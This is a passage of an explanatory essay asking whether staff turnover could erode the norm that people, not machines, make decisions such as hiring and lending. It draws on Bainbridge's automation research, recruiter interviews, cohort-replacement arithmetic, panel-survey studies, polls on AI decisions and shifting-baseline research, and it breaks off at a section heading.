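# Generational turnover and the fading memory of human-made decisions

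## What is the claim about workers who never made the decision themselves?

For decades, employers have handed machines decisions such as how far to open a valve in a chemical plant, whether to grant a loan, and which applicants to interview. The first people to work with such a machine usually made the decision themselves before it arrived, so they can compare how it decides with how they did. When they retire or change jobs, their successors have only seen the machine do it. Some writers on automation worry that the expectation that a person should decide depends on the memory of people deciding. If so, ordinary turnover could remove that expectation from a workplace without anyone having argued against it.

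Recruitment offers a present-day example of this difference. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. One had 13 years of experience, most of it from before chatbots could read a résumé, and said she did not trust AI screening at all. Another had one year of experience. She asks ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description and finds the figure a helpful tip. She could not name a single task she would keep from the AI, though she was sure there must be one. If she went slightly further and forwarded every candidate who scored above some number, she would be passing on a decision she has never made. Two interviews illustrate the difference but prove nothing about recruiters in general.

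In this claim, *delegation* means handing a decision to an automated system, whether by explicit choice or by habit. The *human-authority norm* is the shared expectation that a person, rather than a machine, should make a given decision or be able to overturn it. A *reference point* is a worker's own experience of how people made the decision before automation, which she can compare with the present. An *entry cohort* is everyone who entered a job in the same period, whatever their age, so a 50-year-old who retrains as a recruiter this year belongs with the 22-year-olds who start this year. *Hand-trained* workers learned the job by making its decisions, while *automation-trained* workers learned it when the machine was already making them.

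### Bainbridge's argument about skill

The worry goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She said automation leaves the operator two jobs: watching that the automatic system works, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it does not.

An operator who takes over and meets an unfamiliar fault has to work out a response, which she can do only if she knows how the plant behaves. Bainbridge held that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because, without practical exercises, trainees will understand little of it and remember less. Even knowledge an operator already has becomes harder to recall the less often she needs it. Manual skills also decline without use. An experienced operator can bring the process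 to a new level in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of only monitoring the process, an experienced operator may have a novice's level of skill again.

Workers who only monitor an automated system do not get the practice they would get from making the decisions themselves. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also monitor a system poorly if it has run acceptably for a long time. Later researchers used the term *automation complacency* for checking a machine's work less because it has been reliable.

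The first generation of monitors can do the job only because of what they learned earlier by doing the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants watched by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The plant looks safe while its supervisors still have those skills. She gave no data on the later generations, who had mostly not started work by 1983.

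Strauch, in a 2017 retrospective also called *Ironies of Automation*, found some 1,800 scholarly works citing the original paper and judged that the problems it described were still unresolved. He also notes that earlier experiments by Wickens and Kessel supported one step of its argument. They found that people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

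### Four links from skill to norm

Bainbridge's argument concerns whether operators *can* take over. The claim about turnover concerns whether anyone will still think that they should, and it needs more steps:

1. Newcomers lack the experience. They train after the machine has taken the decision, so they have no reference point.
2. Because they lack it, they do not notice the delegation. What an older colleague sees as a choice the machine took over looks to them like part of the furniture.
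3. Because they do not notice it, they do not object to it.
4. As they replace their elders, the human-authority norm weakens, though no individual has given it up.

Bainbridge's reasoning supports the first link but leaves the other three open. A newcomer can learn from a colleague, a training manual or an angry applicant that people used to make the decisions. She can also object to a machine's authority on principle, even if she remembers no other arrangement. Conversely, many people notice that a decision has been delegated and welcome it. The fourth link also assumes that newcomers don't pick up the norm from the older colleagues they work beside for a few years, which is how people pick up most norms.

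Bainbridge gives one example of hand-trained staff resisting automation. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process back to manual. She explained that operators like to know they have the skill to take over, and that a job reduced to watching is dull and low in status but carries responsibility. The operators may have wanted to use their skills again without having any view about who ought to decide.

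### Three losses that do not imply one another

People now use "deskilling" loosely for most of this. Strictly, *deskilling* means losing a skill, so it can happen only to someone who once had it. *Never-skilling* means failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. Medical educators use both words, and Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* adds a third from a *New England Journal of Medicine* review, "mis-skilling", for trainees who adopt the AI's errors. A literature review, *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, similarly distinguishes the erosion of expertise from "upskilling inhibition", which means having fewer chances to gain it.

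All of these are losses of skill. A workplace can also lose the awareness that a decision is being made at a certain point, or the belief that a person should make it. Any of these three losses can happen without the other two.

Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 on a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Whether or not they are right about their skills, people with that worry have noticed what the AI is doing. Airline passengers are the extreme case, because hardly any could land the aircraft, yet most know it has an autopilot and few would board without a pilot. Bainbridge expected people to keep a place in automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

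People can fail to notice that a decision is being made even when their skill and beliefs are sound. A recruitment director with 27 years' experience told Surati and colleagues that he did not want to make any decisions with AI. He could still judge its work. When his team asked about the seventh item in an AI-written scoring rubric, he saw that it should not have been there. But in his department, Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation with the hiring manager and picks out its themes, and AI then helps draft the interview questions and the rubric. He said that not much is left to do after that. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring that shapes the choice "often before humans realize a decision is being made".

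That reading can be disputed, because the director knows that AI drafts the rubric and just does not count drafting it as deciding. Still, delegation by habit would look much like this to the person doing it, and the director had as good a reference point as anyone. This is a problem for the second link. If veterans miss the delegation too, inexperience is not the only cause of missing it, and automation complacency or convenience may account for much of what turnover would otherwise explain.

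People can also stop believing that a person should make a decision while still knowing how to make it. A chief executive in the same study did not want to hire an applicant whom someone on her team already knew. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on the take-home assessments, and the chief executive hired her. She concluded that it was very important that ChatGPT was "not biased". She knew that its choice went against her own inclination, and on this question she trusted it over herself. She still made the final decision, so her belief had changed only partly. Adding up a bill is a clearer example. Most shopkeepers could do it, know that the till does it, and see no reason why a person should.

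Most studies measure skill, so a finding that trainees cannot do a task unaided is weak evidence about whether they know who is deciding, and weaker evidence about who they think should decide.

### Replacement, persuasion and new rules

The chief executive was persuaded to change her mind, at least a little. Persuasion can be detected by asking the same person before and after, because her answers will differ. Rules can also change without anyone changing their mind, and this usually leaves a dated memo. Surati's recruiters were familiar with this kind of change. One said that her company had made using AI to be more productive a goal for every department in the following year. Another said that the company was asking them to use it.

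Staff turnover leaves neither kind of trace. Even if each worker gave the same answer every time, the average answer would still change as different people came to give it. No one need experience any change. Ecologists call a similar effect a shifting baseline, in which each generation takes the conditions it first met as normal.

These routes can mix. Management may order staff to use a machine, and the people who thought the order odd may then leave. Delegation can also spread without an order. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a 2026 collection of expert views, Daniel Rasmus describes AI as becoming a default source of decisions although nobody really agreed to it. He is describing how decisions pass to AI, though, and staff can hand over a decision out of habit while all of them would still say, if asked, that it belongs to a person.

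### Who holds the worry, and who disputes it

Most current versions of the claim follow Bainbridge closely and concern skill. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, extends her point from the control room to whole professions. He argues that everything looks stable because existing experts still check AI output competently, but firms that have cut junior posts are no longer training those experts' successors. If firms began cutting these posts in 2023, he expects the shortage of experienced people to show only between 2030 and 2045. He says this is a prediction from the structure of incentives and that nobody has yet observed it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge to software agents that carry out many steps on their own, and warn that users may never develop the skills they would need to oversee the agents. *Intelligent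 AI Delegation* (2026) comes closest to the question of authority, describing a human principal who can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the result.

A second group of sources writes about generations. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, says people born before the mid-1990s are the last who spent their formative years in an analogue world and that they remember making decisions without algorithmic recommendations. Of those who come after, she writes, "Their normal will be what we leave them." She expects that within two decades nobody in a position of leadership will remember growing up that way. Her own dates don't support this, since someone born in 1994 will be 52 in 2046, a common age for leaders. Birth year is also only a rough guide to who has made a particular decision themselves. *How AI is rewiring the human brain* makes a similar claim about Generation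 X, which it says built an "analogue foundation first". *The Generational Long View of AI* proposes the name "silent cognitive erosion" for a gradual and often unnoticed weakening of the capacity for oversight while AI systems go on succeeding. It presents its framework as a way of thinking and makes no predictions. These sources are essays and frameworks, and none of them measures what new workers notice or believe.

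The main rival view is that newcomers have different skills that are good enough. One of Surati's recruiters, with five years' experience, doubted that newcomers take as many notes as he did, but thought they might have "an entirely new book of skills". Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe the expert as an "AI orchestrator", who judges work she may be unable to do herself and answers for the outcome. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people feared calculators would ruin schoolchildren's mathematics, but schools adapted. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, quoted in The Week's *The worry is far from fanciful*, accepts that de-skilling is real but says the word covers very different kinds of loss, some trivial and some "oddly generative".

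The replies concern what people need in order to check AI's work. Lovett grants that people can learn to catch obvious errors just by working with AI. But catching a plausible error, such as a risk assessment with correct arithmetic and a bad assumption, takes knowledge of the field, which people have so far gained by doing the work. Rousse and Scapini themselves concede that AI seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs where people used to develop the judgement an orchestrator needs. Mitchell and colleagues add that search engines, another precedent people often cite, return results for a person to evaluate, while agents take actions that a person is expected to authorise as they go.

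That dispute is about competence, and resolving it would not settle what happens to the norm. But the rival view also includes an argument about awareness. Someone whose whole job is assigning work to machines should find it hard to overlook that she is delegating. If so, the second link fails for the workers it describes, and they might defend human authority as firmly as any veteran. The recruiters are a problem for this argument, since they prompted their tools every day and mostly still said that the AI decided nothing.

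## How can a norm fade when nobody changes their mind?

A group's average view can change because members leave and new ones with different views arrive, which sociologists call *cohort replacement*. It can also change because existing members change their minds, which is *within-cohort change*. Both can weaken the human-authority norm, and we can separate their effects with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of turnover

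Divide the staff into entry cohorts. Let w be a cohort's share of the workforce and s the proportion of its members who support the norm. Average support, S, is the sum over cohorts of share times support:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Between two dates both the shares and the support can change, and the change in S splits exactly into two sums:

change in S = Σ (change in w × mean s) + Σ (mean w × change in s)

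Each mean is the average of a cohort's figures on the two dates. The first sum measures cohort replacement, and the second measures change within cohorts. If no cohort changes its view, the second sum is zero and replacement accounts for all of the change.

Suppose a bank automates a lending decision. All its staff on that day were trained when people made the decision, and 80% of them think a person should make it. Everyone who joins later is trained with the automation in place, and only 40% of them think so. Each year a random 5% of staff leave, the bank fills every vacancy, and nobody ever changes their mind.

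After t years, the hand-trained share of staff is 0.95^t, so average support is 40% plus 40 points times 0.95^t. After ten years, 60% of the staff are still hand-trained and support has fallen from 80% to about 64%. Support is about 54% after 20 years and drops below 50% after about 27. At 15% annual turnover, support drops below 50% in under nine years.

| Years since automation | Support if 5% leave each year | Support if 15% leave each year |
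|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 71% | 58% |
| 10 | 64% | 48% |
| 20 | 54% | 42% |
| 30 | 49% | 40% |

In the first year at 5% turnover, support falls by 2 points, which is 5% of the staff times the 40-point gap between the groups. In a department of 100 that is two people, and an annual staff survey would probably miss it. The yearly fall then gets smaller because more and more of the leavers are automation-trained. Support never goes below 40%, the level among the recruits.

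These dates depend on who leaves. If the longest-serving staff always go first, support drops below half after 15 years and the last hand-trained worker is gone after 20. If most of the leavers are recent recruits, hand-trained workers remain much longer. The gap in support between hand-trained workers and recruits matters even more. If 80% of recruits also supported the norm, the bank could replace its entire staff without changing average support. The formula takes this gap as given. According to the claim about turnover, recruits support the norm less because they have no reference point, but they may also pick it up from older colleagues, which would narrow the gap.

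Replacement and persuasion can also happen together. Suppose support falls by 5 points in both groups over the first ten years at 5% turnover, to 75% among the hand-trained and 35% among the automation-trained. Average support ends at 59%, a drop of 21 points. The hand-trained share of staff has fallen by 40 points and their mean support over the period was 77.5%, which takes 31 points off the average. The automation-trained share has risen by 40 points at a mean of 37.5%, which puts 15 back. Replacement therefore accounts for 16 points of the drop, and changed minds for the other 5. (There were no automation-trained staff on the first day, so their starting figure of 40% is a stipulation about what they would have thought.)

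With real staff, the second sum does not always measure changed minds. An analyst might put all automation-trained workers into one cohort when each year's recruits are a little less attached to the norm than the last. The cohort's average would then fall although no member had changed her view, and the formula would count this as within-cohort change. Narrower cohorts solve this problem but not that of selective leaving, where the hand-trained workers who most dislike the machine resign first. The average among the remaining hand-trained staff would then fall too, and only an analyst who followed individuals could distinguish this from persuasion.

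### How often adults change their minds

Replacement matters most if people keep the views they arrived with. Sociologists have tested whether they do with the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run in the United States since 1972. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how a person answers the same question year after year. The first is *settled dispositions*, in which she has a fixed baseline and returns to it, though news or a conversation may change her answer for a while. The second is *active updating*, in which the change lasts and later changes start from her new answer.

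It takes three interviews with the same person to tell these apart, and the GSS panels of 2006 to 2014 interviewed adults three times over four years. If someone's answers wobble around a fixed baseline, her first answer is as good a guide to her third as her second is. If she updates, the second is the better guide, because it already contains whatever changed her mind. Kiley and Vaisey estimated the relative weight of the two:

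expected third answer = α + φβ × second answer + (1 − φ)β × first answer

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. When φ is 0.5, the two earlier answers count equally, as we would expect if dispositions are settled. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence of updating.

One of the questions was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Only the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, look as if they changed their minds for good.

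Kiley and Vaisey ran this test on 183 questions and scales about attitudes and behaviour. They found no evidence of updating on 75 of them. Less than 1% of the sample showed a lasting change on most, and no more than 5% did on any. They concluded that replacement explains much cultural change. For example, they attributed the considerable recent shift in opinion on legalising marijuana mainly to new cohorts.

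Vaisey and Kiley followed this up with a different method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They treated each question in each panel as a separate case, 536 in total, and compared how well the two accounts fitted all three answers. The settled-dispositions account fitted better in 71% of cases, the updating account fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, all about habits or possessions rather than opinions: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar.

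Both methods have limits. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the constant in the 2020 equation absorbs the movement and φ doesn't reflect it. The 2021 paper partly addresses this, since a strict version of its model that allowed no updating and no shift in the average still fitted 83% of cases acceptably. Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5, so the tests may miss some real changes of mind, and four years is a short time in which to observe them. Still, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that on most questions under 1% of people lastingly change their minds in two years, while a firm with 5% annual turnover replaces almost 10% of its staff in the same time.

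Kiley and Vaisey also found that many of the views they studied seemed settled by the age of 18, before most people start a career. If views on machine authority form that early, it may matter little whether someone later learned a job by hand, which would weaken the claim about workers. But of the 108 items that showed some evidence of updating, 22 differed by age in how much people updated, mostly because younger adults updated more. On whether people can be trusted, all the updating was among those aged 30 or under. Older adults updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear views on some of these matters until they have to face them. The question of who should approve a loan is plausibly similar, since few 17-year-olds have thought about it.

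They also found that changes are more likely to last when something outside the person supports them, such as a congregation, a group of friends at a bar or a public party registration. Software that a worker must open every morning might do the same. Staff could then change their minds about a machine more often than GSS respondents changed theirs about politics, and replacement would account for less of any decline in the norm.

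An older study reached a similar conclusion from surveys that interviewed different people each time. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, examined 178 GSS variables from 1975 to 2008. Thirty-four attitudes varied appreciably with age, birth year or survey year. Davis classed 16 of them as driven by cohort and one, approval of sex between teenagers, as driven by age, and could not classify the other 17. He pointed out that the average birth year of respondents kept rising over those years while their average age hardly changed. Even an attitude that people reliably adopt as they get older could therefore not move the national average much, because people were adopting it as fast as others who held it were dying. Davis thought the same reasoning would suit schools, where pupils move through quickly and their average age stays the same, and perhaps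 military officers. Many workplaces are like this too. However, his estimate of the cohort effect includes any effect of the survey year, which he inferred was small but could not measure separately.

For replacement to change opinion, generations must also differ in their views, and sometimes they hardly do. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*, a study of attitudes in the United States, found minimal differences between generations and larger ones between survey years. Opinion became more conservative during the Reagan presidency and more liberal in the 1990s, a reversal that turnover cannot explain.

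### An attitude that people did change

Acceptance of same-sex relationships is the best-known case of Americans changing their minds. In the GSS, the share who thought sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, split this rise into replacement and within-cohort change, using a straight-line version of the arithmetic above. They estimated how acceptance varied with birth year and with survey year. Replacement is the first estimate multiplied by the rise in respondents' average birth year, and within-cohort change is the second multiplied by the number of years elapsed. The two parts add up only roughly to the total because the method fits straight lines.

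| Period | Within-cohort change (points) | Replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

From 2002 to 2018, change within cohorts made up 79% of the total change. Kiley and Vaisey found the same exception, with evidence that people updated their views on all six of their questions about gay rights. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (2018), Lee and Mutz followed the same people from 2008 to 2016 and also noted that opinion had moved too fast for generational replacement alone to explain it.

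The first row of the table shows that acceptance rose by only 3.5 points between 1973 and 1991. More accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones, but falling acceptance within each cohort offset most of the effect on the average. A steady average in a staff survey could hide replacement in the same way.

This attitude was probably different because it was so public. Kranjac and Wagmiller point to the legalisation of same-sex marriage, a debate that turned from morality to civil rights, and the growing number of people who knew someone openly gay, though they cannot say which of these changed people's minds. Kiley and Vaisey stress that political leaders were publicly changing position. A norm about who signs off a loan gets none of this attention, so one might expect it to change by cohort replacement, if it changes at all. But *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via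 cohort replacement*, which compared several countries, suggests that people are more likely to change their minds about things they can easily discuss. Loan approval is not a delicate subject, so by that reasoning people would be more likely to change their minds about it.

Young people don't always carry a trend further. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Eli Finkel have argued that anti-gay bias rose by around 10% in four years, and especially strongly among the youngest adults. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) replied that public polling shows a somewhat different pattern. If the newest cohorts can turn against a trend, newcomers to an automated workplace could also be warier of the machine than the people they replace.

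### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

People's answers can differ for three reasons connected with time. An *age effect* is a change people go through as they get older, whenever they were born. A *period effect* influences everyone in a given year. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people who grew up, or started a job, at different times. These effects are hard to separate because a person's age is the current year minus her birth year, so any two of these numbers fix the third.

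Suppose support for human decisions depends on all of them in straight lines:

support = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Age minus year plus birth year is always zero, so researchers can add any number to the age effect a and the cohort effect c, subtract it from the period effect p, and get the same predictions. Perhaps each generation supports human authority less than the one before, and nobody changes their mind. Or perhaps the generations are alike, and people grow more attached to human authority as they age, but changing times cancel that gain each year. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help. Researchers have to make an assumption that doesn't come from the data, for instance that age makes little difference to the attitude. Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because ageing is a poor explanation if every cohort's view jumps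 in the year a law passes.

Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that their figure for replacement mixes cohort effects with age effects, and that their figure for within-cohort change mixes period effects with age effects. For example, some of the fall in acceptance within cohorts before 1991 may have occurred because people became less tolerant as they aged.

The same problem arises inside a firm, where length of service is the current year minus the year of entry. Long-serving staff might want a person to decide because they once made the decision by hand, or because senior people like to keep decisions. But workplaces automate at different times, so researchers can separate these explanations in a way that national surveys don't allow. Suppose two people of the same age joined the same bank in 2020, one at a branch that automated lending in 2015 and the other at a branch that did so in 2024.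 Only the second learned to make the decision. If they now disagree about who should make it, the reason can't be their ages or their years of service.

### What surveys of attitudes to AI decisions find

The American public as a whole shows little sign so far of having given up the norm. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. More would let it assist, with 34% accepting its help in hiring and 26% in parole. About half (45% to 54%) would keep AI out of such decisions entirely.

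Other polls, with somewhat different wording, had similar results. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* surveyed 1,126 US citizens in June 2026, and 55% would definitely not let AI decide, without human review, whether they got a job they had applied for. A quarter would definitely or probably let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults, asked only about screening, yet just 30% were comfortable with an AI tool screening job applications, 27% loan applications and 23% health insurance claims. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, and 81% wanted both the AI and a human.

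Polls are mixed on whether the young are more willing to let machines decide. The claim about turnover might lead one to expect that they are, since they have had less time to see people do it. YouGov's *Most Americans say AI will reduce the number of jobs* (2026) found that younger adults trust AI more than older ones do. But in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, Gen Z (born 1997 to 2008) opposed the military using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945) supported it by 47% to 32%. Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 people how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for, and those aged 30 to 49 were the most comfortable.

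| Question | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|
| Support the military using AI to select targets (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 24% | 47% |
| Support the military using AI in surveillance for security (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 36% | 48% |
| Trust information from AI most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University, 2026) | 26% | 6% |
| Very or somewhat comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate (Verasight, 2026) | 35% | 22% |

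The first three rows come from the same respondents. Gen Z trusted information from AI more than the oldest group did but was much less willing to let the military use AI, so people can evidently trust a machine's answers without wanting it to decide. Each generation is only a fraction of the sample, so the figures are uncertain, but a reversal this large on target selection is unlikely to be chance. Age may hardly matter for more ordinary decisions. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found only slight differences by age in how comfortable people were with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes or handling their finances.

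Young adults use AI the most, but on broader questions they have become more pessimistic about it than older adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that in February 2026 roughly half of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 14% expected a positive one. In each older group, about four in ten or fewer expected a negative effect. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. The share of people who think AI does worse than a person at making hiring recommendations hardly changed.

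Opinions about AI are also changing too fast for replacement to explain. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose in every age group between 2024 and 2026: from 61% to 73% among those aged 18 to 29, 66% to 74% among those 30 to 49, 69% to 72% among those 50 to 64, and 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. In two years, only about a sixth of the youngest group ages out and is replaced by new 18- and 19-year-olds. For replacement alone to raise that group's figure by 12 points, the newcomers would have had to differ from the people who left by about 72 points, so nearly all of the rise must come from people changing their minds.

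Kiley and Vaisey's results help to explain this. Their strongest evidence of updating came from a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, and it was concentrated in the panel where the president changed between the first two interviews. The same question then referred to a different administration. What "AI" refers to has changed at least as much since 2024. People's overall feelings about AI have been steadier than their forecasts about jobs, though. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier.

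### Why an age gap in a poll proves little about training

Suppose a poll found that young people were much happier than old people for AI to decide who gets a loan. A single survey can't separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, so it wouldn't show whether the young would keep this view for life or drop it later, for example after being refused a mortgage. Generational replacement would produce a lasting change only if they kept it.

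Age is also a poor stand-in for having been trained to do the work by hand, because people enter a job at any age and workplaces automate at different times. It is an imperfect guide to AI exposure too. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 73% of adults aged 18 to 29 used AI personally at least occasionally in November 2025, but that those aged 45 to 59 were catching up fast. Hardly anyone of any age has granted parole or underwritten a mortgage, so if a retired schoolteacher and a student answer questions about these decisions differently, the difference cannot come from one of them having made such decisions. Most people also answer these questions as someone who might be refused, whereas the claim about turnover is about people who work alongside the automated system.

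In a YouGov survey, 59% of workers who use AI at least daily said they would definitely or probably let it evaluate their job performance, compared with 8% of workers who never use it. If daily use makes people more willing to let AI decide, this is within-cohort change, because the same people would have answered differently before they started using it. But people who already accept AI are also more likely to use it, and one survey cannot show which came first. A closer test would compare loan consultants who once set the terms themselves with colleagues who never did.

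Polls of this kind also cannot test whether people notice on their own that a decision has passed to a machine, because a question such as "Should AI decide who is hired?" mentions both the decision and the possibility that AI is making it. A recruiter could sincerely answer no and then go back to forwarding whichever candidates the software had scored highest, without noticing that the software was deciding who advanced.

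## What happens to memories and norms when a whole group is replaced?

Ecologists and social psychologists have studied groups in which newcomers gradually replace older members, though not in the context of automation. Ecologists have found that people who arrive after a decline in nature often don't know there was one. Social psychologists formed small groups in laboratories, swapped the members one at a time, and found that later members often kept up the group's habits for a while, even when there was no good reason for them. The first finding suggests that turnover could erase the memory that people made a decision, and the second suggests that the human-authority norm might survive without that memory.

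### Shifting baselines

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the term "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and judges later losses against that. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller and become its new baseline, so nobody sees the total loss. Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes more seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather, who was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

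In *Environmental Generational Amnesia*, the psychologist Peter Kahn (2026) describes a similar effect in the general public. He says that each generation bases its idea of a normal natural world on what it experienced in childhood, so a more degraded world comes to seem normal. His early work included interviews with children in Houston. Many of them understood what air pollution was but did not think their own city, which was badly polluted, had any. They had no cleaner city to compare it with. Similarly, a recruit might know that machines make decisions without realising that the one on her desk does.

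Pauly's version fits workplaces better than Kahn's because it dates the baseline from the start of a career rather than from childhood. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested it in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005) by surveying 108 Mexican fishers from three generations in an area where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

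Some of this gap is unsurprising, since older fishers have had more years to see a species disappear. It is more telling that few young fishers realised large fish had ever been common. The memory mostly had not been passed on, even though people who had caught those fish were still alive.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries. The studies included 77 measures of what people of different ages or levels of experience thought the environment used to be like, or how they thought it had changed. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 showed a higher baseline among older or more experienced people. For fish and other depleted natural resources, the figure was 22 out of 23. The size of the gap varied widely. In one Alaskan study, the proportion of people who thought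 water had become dirtier and scarcer was over 70% lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while some other studies found almost no difference.

The count is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out how large each difference was and whether it was statistically significant. The studies also averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality, and Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers who found no age gap sometimes didn't publish. None of the studies followed the same people over time, so, like opinion polls, they can't easily separate the effects of age from those of cohort.

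### Veterans can forget too

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of forgetting. In *generational amnesia*, younger people don't know what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now.

To show either kind of amnesia, Papworth and colleagues require biological data showing that the environment changed, and they require people's perceptions to be consistent with those data. If perceptions then differ with age or experience, people may have generational amnesia. If people believe that today's conditions also held in the past, they may have personal amnesia. Without such data, an old fisher's stories of plenty could be a *memory illusion*, in which someone remembers a change that was small or never happened.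 Soga and Gaston found that most of the studies they reviewed lacked detailed historical records. They doubt that this distorted the overall result much, because nearly all the studies came from places where the environment was deteriorating.

British birds allow a better test, because people have counted them for decades. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, 2020) used online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in ten species. Participants' baseline for how common a bird should be appeared to shift with each generation. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a few participants also showed personal amnesia, remembering no change even though they had a good idea of how common the birds were now.

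Personal amnesia complicates the claim about turnover, which assumes that workers who learned to do the task by hand will remember how they did it. A loan officer who has accepted the software's recommendation for 15 years may no longer recall which parts of it she used to work out herself. Her reference point would then fade years before she retired, and a researcher who compared her with new recruits might find little difference between them. She could also make the opposite mistake and remember her colleagues weighing each application with care when most of them had applied a crude rule in two minutes. To check her account, a researcher would need old case files or procedure manuals, just as ecologists use bird counts to check people's memories of past bird populations.

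Jones, Turvey and colleagues also examined whether people who know less about a decline care less about stopping it, by asking participants how important it was to conserve the three most threatened species in the study. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely both to know how the bird was declining and to support conserving it. The cuckoo did not show this pattern. The results for the first two species are some evidence that losing a memory can weaken a belief about what people should do, but older people may know more about birds and want to protect them simply because they are more interested in birds.

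Professionals may forget less. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, studied people who manage nature reserves in the UK. Managers' experience had no significant effect on their views of a species' current, maximum possible or target abundance. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter in practice. Experience did affect how much priority managers gave to conserving some species, but only one of the six species showed signs of generational amnesia, and its baseline seemed to be rising.

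Reserve managers are more like bank staff than fishers are. They have professional training and can usually look up past counts instead of relying on what they have seen. If that is why their baselines hold steady, an office with good records of how people used to make a decision might not need anyone who remembers making it.

### Traditions in the laboratory

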